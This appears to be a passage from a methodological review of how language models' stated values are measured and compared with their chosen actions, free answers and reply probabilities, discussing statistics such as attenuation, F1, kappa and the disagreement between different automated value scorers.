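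In the published paper, Shen and colleagues describe most of the correlations as weak, between 0.2 and 0.4. They had given 0.1 to 0.3 in a preprint. For profiles from generated text, the correlation reached about 0.4 for the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For smaller models and those that followed instructions poorly, it was not significant or negative. The table gives Pearson correlations for the two largest models, before and after correcting for the models' preference for certain option labels.

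| Model | Scoring method | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Token logits | 0.327 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Sequence perplexity | 0.334 | 0.367 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | Token logits | 0.346 | 0.403 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | Sequence perplexity | 0.361 | 0.393 |

A correlation of 0.35 means the profile accounts for about 12% of the variance in the ratings. If both measures followed a normal distribution, someone who knew only whether an action's weight was above average could correctly guess whether its rating was above average 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

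The test pools ratings across scenarios, which may make the link look weaker than it is. Suppose the profile gives the two actions in each of two scenarios weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A model rates the actions 9 and 8 in the scenario where both are pleasant, and 4 and 3 in the one where both are unpleasant. The profile predicts the preferred action correctly both times, but the correlation over the four ratings is only 0.20. Subtracting each scenario's average rating first would raise it to 1. This could affect the test's results because all the actions had to be acceptable, so a model may rate both options in a scenario similarly.

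### How noise shrinks a correlation

Random noise also weakens a correlation, an effect known as attenuation. If the noise in the two measures is independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of profile × reliability of ratings)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. So an observed correlation of 0.3 could mean that a model's values are only weakly related to the actions it prefers, or that they are closely related but both measures are unreliable.

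Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the profile and action-rating reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. Shen and colleagues do not report these reliabilities. For an observed 0.35 to reflect a true 0.6, the two would have to multiply to about 0.34. Profiles averaged over nine formats are probably quite reliable for the largest models. If their reliability were 0.9, that of the action ratings would have to be only about 0.38, which is possible but would need checking.

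Removing label preferences raised the correlations by only 0.03 to 0.06, so this source of error explains little. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' repeated answers raised the average correlations from 0.23–0.33 to 0.26–0.40. Noise explained some of the models' disagreement with the survey, but most of it remained.

The correction works only for random noise. If the scenario writer misjudged which action expresses a value, better measurement won't help. If the same bias affects the profile and the ratings, the correlation may be too high rather than too low.

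Human data also help interpret a weak correlation, since people don't always act on the values they report. *Knowing But Not Doing* compares ten models with 47 people. Both groups completed the 40-item PVQ and responded to dilemmas based on Reddit posts by choosing one of four actions, each expressing a different value. The correlation between the questionnaire and the choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. When people saw the same dilemma again with the options in a new order, they gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time, so noise presumably lowered their correlation as well.

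The gap between 0.32 and 0.41 is weak evidence that models are less consistent than people. Each profile has only ten values, so the 95% confidence interval for one profile's correlation of 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79. Averaging over ten models would normally narrow the interval a lot, but these models' answers were so similar that they hardly count as ten independent cases.

### Stated values and chosen actions in 12 countries

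*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) combined country context with a choice between actions. It crossed 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, and 56 values from Schwartz's theory, giving 7,392 cases. For each case, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it. Annotators from nine of the countries checked a sample of 90 of the 14,784 actions and judged 88% to be correct.

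Shen, Clark and Mitra prompted each model to answer as someone from the country in question. The model first rated its agreement with the value or its resemblance to a person who held it. In a separate task, it chose between the two actions. They used eight prompts for each task and shuffled the order of the actions. They then averaged the answers, reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree", and compared the two tasks.

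Their main measure is the F1 score, which they calculate for "disagree" answers:

F1 = 2 × both disagree / (2 × both disagree + mismatches)

The formula excludes cases in which the model agrees with the value and chooses the matching action, although these are by far the most common. The table shows results for five of the seven models.

| Model | Rejected the value, chose the action for it | Accepted the value, chose the action against it | All mismatches | F1 |
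|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,385 | 36 | 19.2% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 729 | 415 | 15.5% | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 695 | 497 | 16.1% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 413 | 789 | 16.3% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 284 | 802 | 14.7% | 0.43 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's actions matched its stated values in about 81% of cases, even though its F1 was 0.18. The models also rank differently by F1 than by mismatch rate. Llama 3.3 70B had fewer mismatches than GPT-4o mini but a lower F1. GPT-4o had the lowest mismatch rate of the seven models, 14.2%, but its F1 was lower than GPT-4o mini's in every country except India, where they tied.

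The percentage of matches also has a weakness, because a model that answers yes to everything would get 100%. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to this on the actions. Its F1 and mismatches imply that it chose the action expressing the value about 97% of the time, so its choices carried very little information. Cohen's kappa corrects for matches expected by chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is roughly 0.14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.47 for GPT-4o mini. The ranking by F1, which put GPT-3.5 Turbo well below GPT-4o mini, was therefore correct, even though F1 scores are easy to misread.

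F1 also varied between countries. GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.51 and 0.39. Several models scored lower on African and Asian countries than on North American and European ones. The models may know less about the African and Asian countries, but F1 also tends to fall when a model disagrees with fewer values. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the match rates and kappas for each country.

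Random variation between prompts probably explains only some of the mismatches, because in each task about seven of the eight prompts, on average, led to the same answer. The wording of the actions is a more serious concern. In a case about work in India, a model rejected "social power", which the list defines as control over others and dominance. It then chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen, Clark and Mitra count this as a mismatch, but many people who dislike dominating others would do the same as managers.

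### Responding, predicting and telling models apart

A probe could pass both of Shen and colleagues' tests even if every model had the same profile. *Knowing But Not Doing* found something close to this. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were asked to choose the action that best expressed a given value, they were right 88.7% of the time on average. When they were told to act as a person who strongly held the value, accuracy fell only slightly, with the largest drop being 3.9 points for Gemini. Without these instructions, the value profiles from the dilemmas correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair of the ten models. For pairs of people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

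The models could have made different choices despite the figure of 0.99, because each profile only counts how often a model chose each value over thousands of dilemmas. If one model chose benevolence in the first dilemma and security in the second, and another did the reverse, their totals would be equal. Correlations between uncentred profiles can also hide small but stable differences, as they did with the moral stories described earlier. Still, a researcher who saw only how well these models followed instructions to adopt a value would have no reason to expect their ordinary profiles to be so similar.

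A profile can also predict a model's action ratings simply because all the models have the same priorities. To test whether a profile is specific to its own model, a researcher could correlate it with the action ratings of every model. If Qwen's profile correlated at 0.35 with Qwen's ratings and at 0.34 with Llama's, it would mostly describe priorities that the two models share. If the correlation with Llama's ratings were only 0.10, the profile would describe something particular to Qwen. Shen and colleagues already have the data for this comparison, since all their models answered the same questions and rated the same actions.

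A probe can also separate models without predicting what they prefer to do. In almost all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mismatches, it rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it, while in most of Llama 3.3 70B's, it accepted a value and then chose an action that didn't express it. These mismatches would therefore help tell the two models apart. But the cause could be that GPT-3.5 Turbo tends to choose whichever action sounds more positive, in which case the difference would reveal little about either model's values.

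## Whether a profile survives a change of task or scorer

A model's habits in one kind of task can look like values. Suppose one model readily agrees with cautious statements and another doesn't. They would reliably get different security scores on a questionnaire, but they might make the same choices when security conflicts with privacy and give users the same advice.

The analysis of variance described earlier can allow for this with one more term:

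centred score = (model × value) + (model × value × task) + noise

The first term is the part of a model's priorities that appears in every task, and the second is the part that appears in only one. A study with a single task can't separate them, however many wordings and option orders it averages over. If their variances are 0.04 and 0.06 respectively, centred profiles from the same task will correlate at almost 1 once averaging has removed the noise, but profiles from different tasks will correlate at only 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 0.4.

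With free answers, the scorer is another possible source of differences.

### The same situations as ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), by the group that studied which values models confuse, compares tasks directly. It uses 5,144 situations: 3,000 from AIRiskDilemmas, 1,360 everyday conflicts from DailyDilemmas, 680 from MoralChoice and 104 from Value Portrait. Each situation comes with two possible responses, or five in Value Portrait. The group tested 35 configurations (open models with fixed settings), including 20 instruction-tuned models and 15 base models.

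For every situation, each configuration did three tasks. It rated each response separately, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", chose between every pair of responses in both orders, and wrote its own short answer without seeing the responses. Later it chose between that answer and each prepared response, again in both orders. Together with the 40-item PVQ, the main tasks came to 978,040 requests.

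A model's results can differ greatly between tasks, as GLM-4.7 Flash's did in one situation. It gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and building a support network, but when it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce attorney and focused on safety and regaining control.

Chetvergov and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings predict its choices. A model got 1 point for choosing the response it had rated higher, 0 for choosing the other, and half a point if it had rated both the same. Ratings predicted choices in 10 of the 17 configurations with usable data. Those ten had a median score of 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The other seven also scored above 0.5 in all four sources but gave too few valid answers to meet the study's criteria, so ratings probably predict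 choices in more than 10 of the 17.

Ties make the score of 0.73 harder to interpret. A model could get it by never giving equal ratings and choosing its higher-rated response 73% of the time, or by giving equal ratings in 54% of pairs and choosing its higher-rated response in all the others.

A scorer labelled the values in every prepared response and every free answer. Chetvergov and colleagues combined these labels with the ratings and choices to get one profile per task. The table shows how closely a model's ranking of the ten Schwartz values in one task matched its ranking in another.

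| Tasks | Configurations | Median rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 14 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

The 0.73 figure probably overstates how well priorities carry over from ratings to choices. Both profiles use the same prepared responses and labels, so if the scorer mislabels obedience as a wish for safety, the error affects both in the same way. Free answers are new text, which the scorer may mislabel differently.

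The correlation of 0.04 has the opposite problem, because the task, the situations and the scoring all change at once. The PVQ has its own scoring key, so it needs no scorer. On average, conformity ranked ninth on the PVQ but first in ratings, second in choices and third in free answers. Universalism ranked second on the PVQ and ninth in free answers. Power ranked in the bottom three on every measure.

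These correlations compare each model only with itself, so, like the tests in the previous section, they could be just as high if all the models had the same priorities.

The choice of situations also affects the profile. In free answers, security ranked first on AIRiskDilemmas and MoralChoice, conformity on DailyDilemmas, and benevolence on Value Portrait. A model could therefore seem to change its priorities when only the questions had changed.

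### Option order and a model's own answers

Option order affected the choices of all 18 configurations with enough valid data. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second. Ministral 8B picked the first option 66% of the time, and Llama 3 8B Instruct picked it 39% of the time.

All 17 eligible configurations preferred their own earlier answers to the prepared responses. Chetvergov and colleagues counted +1 when a model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 when it chose the prepared response in both, and 0 when its choice changed with the order. The median was 0.79, so the model chose its own answer in both orders in at least 79% of comparisons.

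This is the strongest link between tasks in the study, and it doesn't depend on a scorer. But a model may prefer its own answer because the style is familiar, or because the answer is longer and more detailed than a prepared response. A useful control would have each model compare the prepared responses with another model's free answer. If it chose that answer just as often as its own, the preference would have little to do with the model's own values.

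### Shuffled situations and missing answers

Two value profiles can look alike for reasons that have nothing to do with the situation. If a model mentions benevolence in almost every answer and also rates kind responses highly, its ratings in one situation will resemble its free answer in any other. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore compared the similarity within each situation with the similarity after shuffling the situations:

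effect = average cosine for the same situation − average cosine for shuffled situations

They shuffled only within each source so that a general difference between, say, AI dilemmas and family dilemmas would not count as a match. If the average cosine were 0.60 for the same situation and 0.53 after shuffling, the effect would be the difference, 0.07.

The median effect between ratings and free answers was 0.07. The effect was positive in all 18 configurations with enough data for an estimate, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 14. The models' answers therefore shared some situation-specific values with their ratings, though not many.

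A model can have stable general priorities and still show a small effect, because the shuffled baseline removes those priorities. A model that expressed the same values in every situation and task would have an effect of zero. The rank correlations in the table are better evidence about general priorities.

Phi-3 Medium wrote a free answer to every situation but gave no valid ratings or choices. Replacing the missing answers with zeros would make the model appear perfectly neutral about everything. It would also shrink real effects, as spreading refusals evenly over the options does.

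Chetvergov and colleagues exclude invalid answers and require at least 80% valid data in each of the four sources before they count a result as supported. They keep the zeros for choices that change with option order, because the model did answer but showed no stable preference.

No configuration met the 80% requirement for comparing value profiles between tasks, mainly because the scorer found no value in many free answers. So the study does not establish whether a model's ratings and its free answers express the same profile.

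### How a scorer reads free text

Chetvergov and colleagues used Generative Psychometrics as their main method. First, a language model breaks a text into short statements that each make sense alone, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for this purpose, then estimates whether each statement is relevant to a value, and whether it supports or opposes it. If the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the statement takes a side, its score is

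w = p(support) − p(oppose)

A statement with an 80% probability of supporting universalism and a 10% probability of opposing it would score 0.7. Otherwise the value counts as unmeasured. Averaging the scores over all statements gives the profile.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* reports that ValueLlama classified relevance correctly in 90.0% of cases and support or opposition in 91.5%. The 200 test items came from psychological questionnaires, where values are usually much more explicit than in ordinary advice.

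In the same study, this method's profiles of 17 models fitted Schwartz's circle better than questionnaire profiles did. The study attributes this partly to what ValueLlama learned in training about how values relate, so some of the structure may come from the scorer rather than the 17 models. The same problem would affect *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses this method to score 693 model subjects' answers to 123 prompts, then derives a system of values from correlations in the scores.

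Another of its results shows how a task can favour one probe. The value profiles predicted which models were safer with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for questionnaires. But the profiles in this test came from answers to prompts from the safety benchmark's collection, while the questionnaires asked about values in general. Some of the advantage probably came from using similar prompts for the profile and the safety score.

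*Value FULCRA* (2023) pairs model outputs with ten scores, one per Schwartz value, each −1, 0 or 1. Researchers can train a model on these pairs to predict all ten scores from a complete text. Another scorer uses DeBERTa, an older language model, trained on arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. It detects whether a value is present but not whether the text approves of it, so a reply condemning the pursuit of power could count towards power.

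### Flat profiles that come from the scorer

Chetvergov and colleagues applied five versions of these scorers to the same free answers. In the table, a value is "active" if its score is high enough to count as expressed.

| Scorer | Answers with any nonzero score | Answers with several active values | Median gap between the top two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Psychometrics with ValueLlama | 53.1% | 26.4% | 0.300 |
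| Generative Psychometrics with DeBERTa | 96.3% | 0.3% | 0.290 |
| DeBERTa, sentence by sentence | 97.1% | 1.1% | 0.306 |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | 97.1% | 12.6% | 0.317 |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 95.7% | 0.00024 |

ValueLlama scored almost half of the answers zero for every value. Including those zeros in an average would shrink a difference of 0.4 between two models on the remaining answers to about 0.2. An audit covered eight answers that ValueLlama scored as zero and DeBERTa scored highly. All eight contained an explicit statement about values, so a zero doesn't mean that an answer lacked values.

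FULCRA causes flatness in the opposite way, by giving several values nearly the same high score. The top two differ by only 0.00024, so a trivial change in wording could change which comes first. A researcher who recorded only the top value of each answer would get results close to chance.

Which values rank highest also depends on the scorer. Given the same extracted statements, ValueLlama ranked universalism ninth out of ten across the configurations, while DeBERTa ranked it first. ValueLlama and sentence-by-sentence DeBERTa gave the same top value for only 31.3% of individual answers.

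To see which scorer was closest to human judgment, three people labelled the values in 200 of the answers. They agreed only moderately, with pairs giving the same verdict on whether a value was present 73.8% of the time. Chetvergov and colleagues used the majority verdict to calculate how often each scorer scored a present value higher than an absent one. Guessing would give 50%. FULCRA reached 89%, DeBERTa on extracted statements 78%, and ValueLlama 59%.

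FULCRA's lead is surprising given its flat scores, but many answers may contain several values, and a scorer can be good at detecting which values are present without identifying which matters most. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, since FULCRA's figure covers only the 91 answers for which its scores were available, and ValueLlama was trained to detect whether a text supports or opposes a value, not just whether the value is present.

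### Why similar model rankings do not validate the scorers

Despite these disagreements, all five scorers put the models in almost the same order. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked 17 configurations by how consistent they were between tasks:

consistency = 100 × √(B × V)

B measures how well ratings predict choices, and V measures how similar value profiles are across tasks, with a penalty for missing data. The rankings from the other four scorers correlated with ValueLlama's at 0.966 to 0.988.

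One reason is that B comes directly from the models' ratings and choices, so it is the same whichever scorer a researcher uses. The share of usable answers also varied between models in a similar way for every scorer. Both would make the rankings agree even if the scorers assigned quite different values to the texts.

The ranking also doesn't measure whether the labels are right. If a scorer always swapped the labels "benevolence" and "power", the cosine similarities between profiles would not change, so V and the ranking would stay the same, even though the profiles would now describe kind models as power-hungry. Validating a scorer requires checking its labels on individual texts, as the three annotators did.

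### Replies that people with a value identify with

The scorers above look for values a text expresses. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead asked which texts people with a given value identify with. They collected 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each, making 520 items. Then 681 people, about 46 per item, rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and completed the 21-item PVQ.

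A reply became an item for security if people who scored higher on security also identified more with that reply. The correlation had to be at least 0.3 and statistically significant. Han and colleagues found 549 correlations of that size, positive or negative, across all pairs of replies and values.

The two meanings of a text's value give very different results. When Han and colleagues tested a sample of texts from the FULCRA dataset in this way, only 10% matched their original labels. Chetvergov and colleagues also found almost no correlation between any of their scorers and the links in Value Portrait. Neither side is necessarily wrong. A reply about locking doors expresses security, but people may identify with it whether or not security matters more to them than other values.

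But some of the 549 links are probably accidental. The 520 replies and ten values make 5,200 combinations, and with 46 raters about 4% of unrelated combinations would pass the threshold by chance. That could account for up to about 220 of the links.

Han and colleagues then asked 44 models how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. They averaged the ratings over six prompts, three of them with the options reversed, and centred the results. Most models had similar profiles, scoring high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on tradition, power and achievement, so realistic queries alone did not make the models look very different.

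Smaller models gave nearly the same score to every value. Han and colleagues interpret this as less variation in how small models respond to complex situations. Selection bias could also be the cause, since it tends to be stronger in small models and averaging over both option orders turns it into flat scores.

### Questionnaires and the probability of replies

A model's rating of a realistic reply is still a self-report. Song and colleagues avoided self-reports by measuring the probability that each of eight open models assigned to replies from Value Portrait. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. A value's score is the average log probability of the replies linked to it, with every query counting equally.

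Song and colleagues compared these scores with the same models' PVQ profiles. The rankings of the ten values from the 40-item and 21-item PVQ correlated at 0.74 on average. The rankings from reply probabilities correlated with those two rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28. For the 40-item PVQ, this correlation ranged from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

Raw log probability is summed over tokens, so longer replies tend to score lower. If each token has a log probability of −1, a reply of 50 tokens scores −50 and one of 70 tokens scores −70. Values linked to longer replies would then rank lower because of length alone. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average log probability per token, and the questionnaires still agreed significantly better with each other than with the replies.

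GPT-4o wrote all the prepared replies, so the probability a model assigns to them may also depend on how closely its style resembles GPT-4o's. But the replies weren't especially unnatural for the models tested. When Song and colleagues ranked the five prepared replies to each query together with ten the model had written, the best prepared reply was typically fourth out of 15.

People's questionnaire profiles are related to the Value Portrait replies they identify with, which makes the low correlations more interesting. Song and colleagues estimated the links between replies and values from four fifths of the human participants. In the remaining fifth, people identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles.

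A likely reason for the gap in models is that they can identify which values questionnaire items target. Their average F1 scores on this task were 0.69 to 0.83 for questionnaire items but 0.09 for Value Portrait items. After the PVQ was reworded to make its target values less obvious, those values explained 43.2% of the variance between items, down from 52.6%. That drop was not statistically significant, although a similar test with a personality questionnaire found a larger, clearer drop.

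Instruction tuning changed both the PVQ profile and the reply probabilities in four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, but the two changes were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of −0.10. A developer who checked only the PVQ to see whether training had changed a model's values could therefore be badly misled about its replies.

The same applied to personas. When the prompt gave a model an age, gender, education or political position, its PVQ-40 profile usually moved in the direction of the corresponding human group, with an average cosine of 0.60. For reply probabilities, the average was −0.03. Earlier sections described following a persona on a questionnaire as an easy test for a probe to pass. It is also weak evidence that the persona affects the model's advice.

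### Short and long answers

Models may also express different priorities depending on how much they write. Nair and Wang tested this in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) with base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and OLMo 7B. For short answers, the models chose one of two actions in each of the 1,360 situations in DailyDilemmas, which links each action to a set of values from a list of 301. In one dilemma, disclosing a health condition stands for honesty and courage, and keeping it secret stands for privacy and independence. Nair and Wang used TrueSkill to calculate a score for each value from the models' choices, treating each set of values as a team.

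For long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with their highest-priority values first. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument. A value's position was the point where it first appeared, as a fraction of the number of arguments, so a value that first appeared in the second of ten arguments had a position of 0.2. Nair and Wang averaged each value's positions over all answers that mentioned it and reversed the sign, so that earlier values scored higher.

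Scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Instruction tuning or similar training modestly improved agreement. Scores from answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with scores from answers with 5.

Some of the gap between short and long answers may come from the scoring. A value can rise in the short-answer ranking because it is often on the same team as a more important one. In the long-answer ranking, a value that comes first in three answers and is missing from the rest ranks above one that comes second in every answer, because only answers that mention a value count towards its score. Nair and Wang's comparison between lengths avoids most of this problem because it uses one scoring rule throughout. But a five-argument answer has room for fewer values, so its scores are based on less data and are probably noisier.
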